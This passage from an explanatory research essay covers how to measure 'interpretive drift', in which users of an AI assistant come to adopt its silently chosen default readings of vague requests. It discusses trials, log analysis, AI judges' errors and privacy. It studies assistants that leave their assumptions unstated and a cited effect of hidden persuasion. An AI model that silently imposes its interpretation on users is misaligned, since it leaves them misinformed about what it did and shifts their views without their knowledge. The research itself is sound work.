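The two versions are fairly close after ten exposures, so a short study could easily confuse them. Several results would count against the simple model:

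- The shift shrinks during a break from the assistant.
- It levels off well short of the assistant's view.
- Each exposure has as much effect as the last, or more, even as the gap narrows.
- People who start far from the assistant's view move no further than people who start close to it.
- People who see a balanced mixture of readings move just as much.

The last comparison also guards against mistaking regression to the mean for a closing gap. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a more moderate one the next, with or without an assistant.

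### Telling drift from learning

A change in the manager's view may be an improvement. She might discover from the revenue lists that her largest accounts also bring in new customers, which would be a good reason to reward them. That would be learning, because her new reading serves her purpose. In drift, users move towards the assistant's default whether or not it serves their purpose.

When a question has a known answer, researchers can estimate the two influences separately. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and fitted this equation:

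change in forecast = b₀ + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

Here b₁ measures movement towards the truth and b₂ any additional movement towards the model. The forecasts moved in the models' direction, but b₂ was only 0.023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.023, so it doesn't rule out drift. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

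This method works only if the model is sometimes wrong. When its forecast matches the truth, both influences point in the same direction and can't be told apart.

Researchers can't check an assistant's interpretation of a vague request against an outcome, but they can randomly assign its default interpretation. Suppose all managers have the same task, protecting the company's profit, and initially choose the bigger spender in 50 per cent of pairs. Half then receive revenue rankings for two months, while the other half receive profit rankings. The two groups should end up choosing the bigger spender at about the same rate if managers learn only what serves the task, but at increasingly different rates if they drift.

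They could also do both. If the revenue group ends at 45 per cent and the profit group at 25 per cent, the average has fallen by 15 points, which could reflect learning. The 20-point difference between the groups comes from the default. Some of it might still reflect learning, because the groups saw different facts about their customers. Researchers could check by showing everyone both rankings and then retesting both groups. Any difference that remains is harder to explain by missing information.

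### A randomised trial of silent and stated assumptions

The simplest trial gives two groups the same revenue-ranked lists over several weeks. The assistant says nothing about the ranking to one group, but for the other it adds a line such as "ranked by revenue; by profit, the order reverses". All participants compare pairs of customers without the assistant before the trial, at the end, and a month or two later. The researchers mix in unrelated questions so that participants don't guess the purpose.

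For a difference of d standard deviations, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. That may still be too few, because the eight-week test of hidden persuasion described earlier found an effect of only 0.034 standard deviations, which would take about 13,600 people per group to detect. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the number needed for a difference of 0.1 to about 800 per group.

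People also drop out of long studies. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) measured misconceptions again after ten days and two months, and 8 to 20 per cent of each group had left by the second follow-up. With 20 per cent dropout, a trial that needs 1,570 people per group at the end should recruit about 1,960. Uneven dropout could also bias the result, for instance if people who read the notes became annoyed and left.

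A long trial like this is feasible. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a study run with OpenAI in which researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI every day for a month about personal matters, other topics or whatever they liked.

The trial shouldn't tell participants which lists matched their intentions. The first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people can learn within a few interactions how much to rely on an assistant if they see the correct answer each time. People rarely get such prompt feedback in ordinary use, so a trial that provided it would probably underestimate drift.

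Researchers should also ask participants at follow-up whether they use other AI tools. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave some patients access to a chatbot for one medical visit. Months later, they were still having more diagnostic tests than other patients, although they could no longer use that chatbot. The study suggests that the chatbot may have changed what patients asked their doctors for, or that the patients may have kept consulting other AI tools.

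The two-group trial can show whether a note makes a difference, but not how much people drift overall. If notes have no effect, both groups will drift equally and the difference between them will be zero, however large the drift is. A four-group design could measure drift by varying the default (revenue or profit) as well as the note. The difference between the revenue and profit groups measures drift, and comparing that difference with and without notes shows how much the notes reduce it. Detecting a reduction of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,140 people in each group, or about 12,560 in total.

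### What ordinary logs can show

Logs cost much less than a trial and record real requests. The clearest signs of a misreading are in the user's next messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) distinguishes between rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, explaining how to fix it and asking for missing information. *TRACE* (2026), a system for finding faults in AI agents, also looks for phrases such as "I meant…", repeated questions and abandoned sessions, and gives more weight to the more reliable signals.

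All of these record misreadings that the user noticed. To count the rest, researchers need a separate estimate of how often the assistant misreads requests, for example from asking a random sample of users what they meant. If the assistant misreads 10 per cent of requests and users correct it on 3 per cent of requests, they leave 70 per cent of the misreadings uncorrected. Users will have noticed some of these without saying so, which makes 70 per cent an upper limit on the share they missed.

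A fall in corrections over time is especially hard to interpret. The assistant may have improved, or users may have learned to write clearer requests, stopped checking, or come to share the assistant's interpretation of their requests. Only the last is interpretive drift, and the correction rate would look the same in every case.

Researchers can also check whether users adopt the assistant's wording. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, as the difference between two probabilities:

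convergence = P(user uses a word | the assistant just used it) − P(user uses it at all)

For common nouns in English, users scored 0.141. People talking to other people scored between 0.104 and 0.132, so users copied ChatGPT's nouns only slightly more than people copied each other's. ChatGPT copied its users far more, scoring 0.442. Convergence didn't grow consistently as conversations went on.

These scores come from single conversations, so they can't show whether someone uses a word weeks later. A user can also adopt a word without adopting the assistant's interpretation. If the manager starts typing "top customers by revenue", she may have forgotten about profit, or she may have learned to say what she wants. Her wording when she wants a list for another purpose would be more informative.

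For longer texts, researchers can compare the user's final work with the assistant's. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a quarter of the plans that people wrote after receiving AI advice were more than 80 per cent similar to the advice, compared with 1 per cent of plans written without it. This comparison measures copying, so researchers can learn little from it about what people would write on their own.

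### Errors by AI judges

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so researchers would use a language model to find silent assumptions. Current models can be very bad at this. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to check answers to financial questions, giving it the data and a description of what each figure meant. It approved 42 of 52 answers that had silently chosen one reading of a vague question. It also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers, a higher rejection rate (28 per cent) than for the silent readings (19 per cent).

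This was partly due to the instructions, which were to check whether each answer addressed the question as asked. An answer that silently assumes one reading of a vague question passes that check. Yadav and colleagues suggest requiring each answer to include the interpretation it relies on, but they have not tested this.

With a better judge, researchers can correct for its known errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula:

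true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. If these are 80 and 95 per cent, and the judge flags 12.5 per cent of conversations, the corrected rate is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 10 per cent. For GPT-6.1 Sol in the test above, the denominator would be about −0.09. Dividing by a number so close to zero greatly magnifies small errors in the other figures, so the corrected rate would be too uncertain to use.

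*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, in which people label a random sample of the same conversations and researchers subtract the judge's average error from its overall rate. If the judge flags 2.5 percentage points more of the sample than people do, researchers lower its overall rate by 2.5 points.

Both methods need a fresh set of human labels for each group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set to correct the results for several models can create false differences between them. The same could happen in a trial, because a judge may identify the reading more accurately when an answer states its assumption. That difference in accuracy could then look like an effect of the note.

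### Privacy

Measuring drift in logs requires linking one person's conversations over months, which is far more intrusive than reading separate ones. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, which is partly why they mostly rated the potential for harm. A study of drift could instead recruit volunteers who agree to share their history and answer occasional questions about what they meant. But volunteers may be more careful than other users, and the questions could make them more alert to ambiguity.

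Companies could also keep less information. Yadav and colleagues propose, but have not tested, having financial assistants log the interpretation behind each answer. For the manager's request, the entry might contain only "top customers: revenue, chosen by default". A company could count such entries for each user, delete the conversations and publish only totals for large groups. The totals would show how often people encounter the same default, but the company would still have to ask people whether it changed their views.
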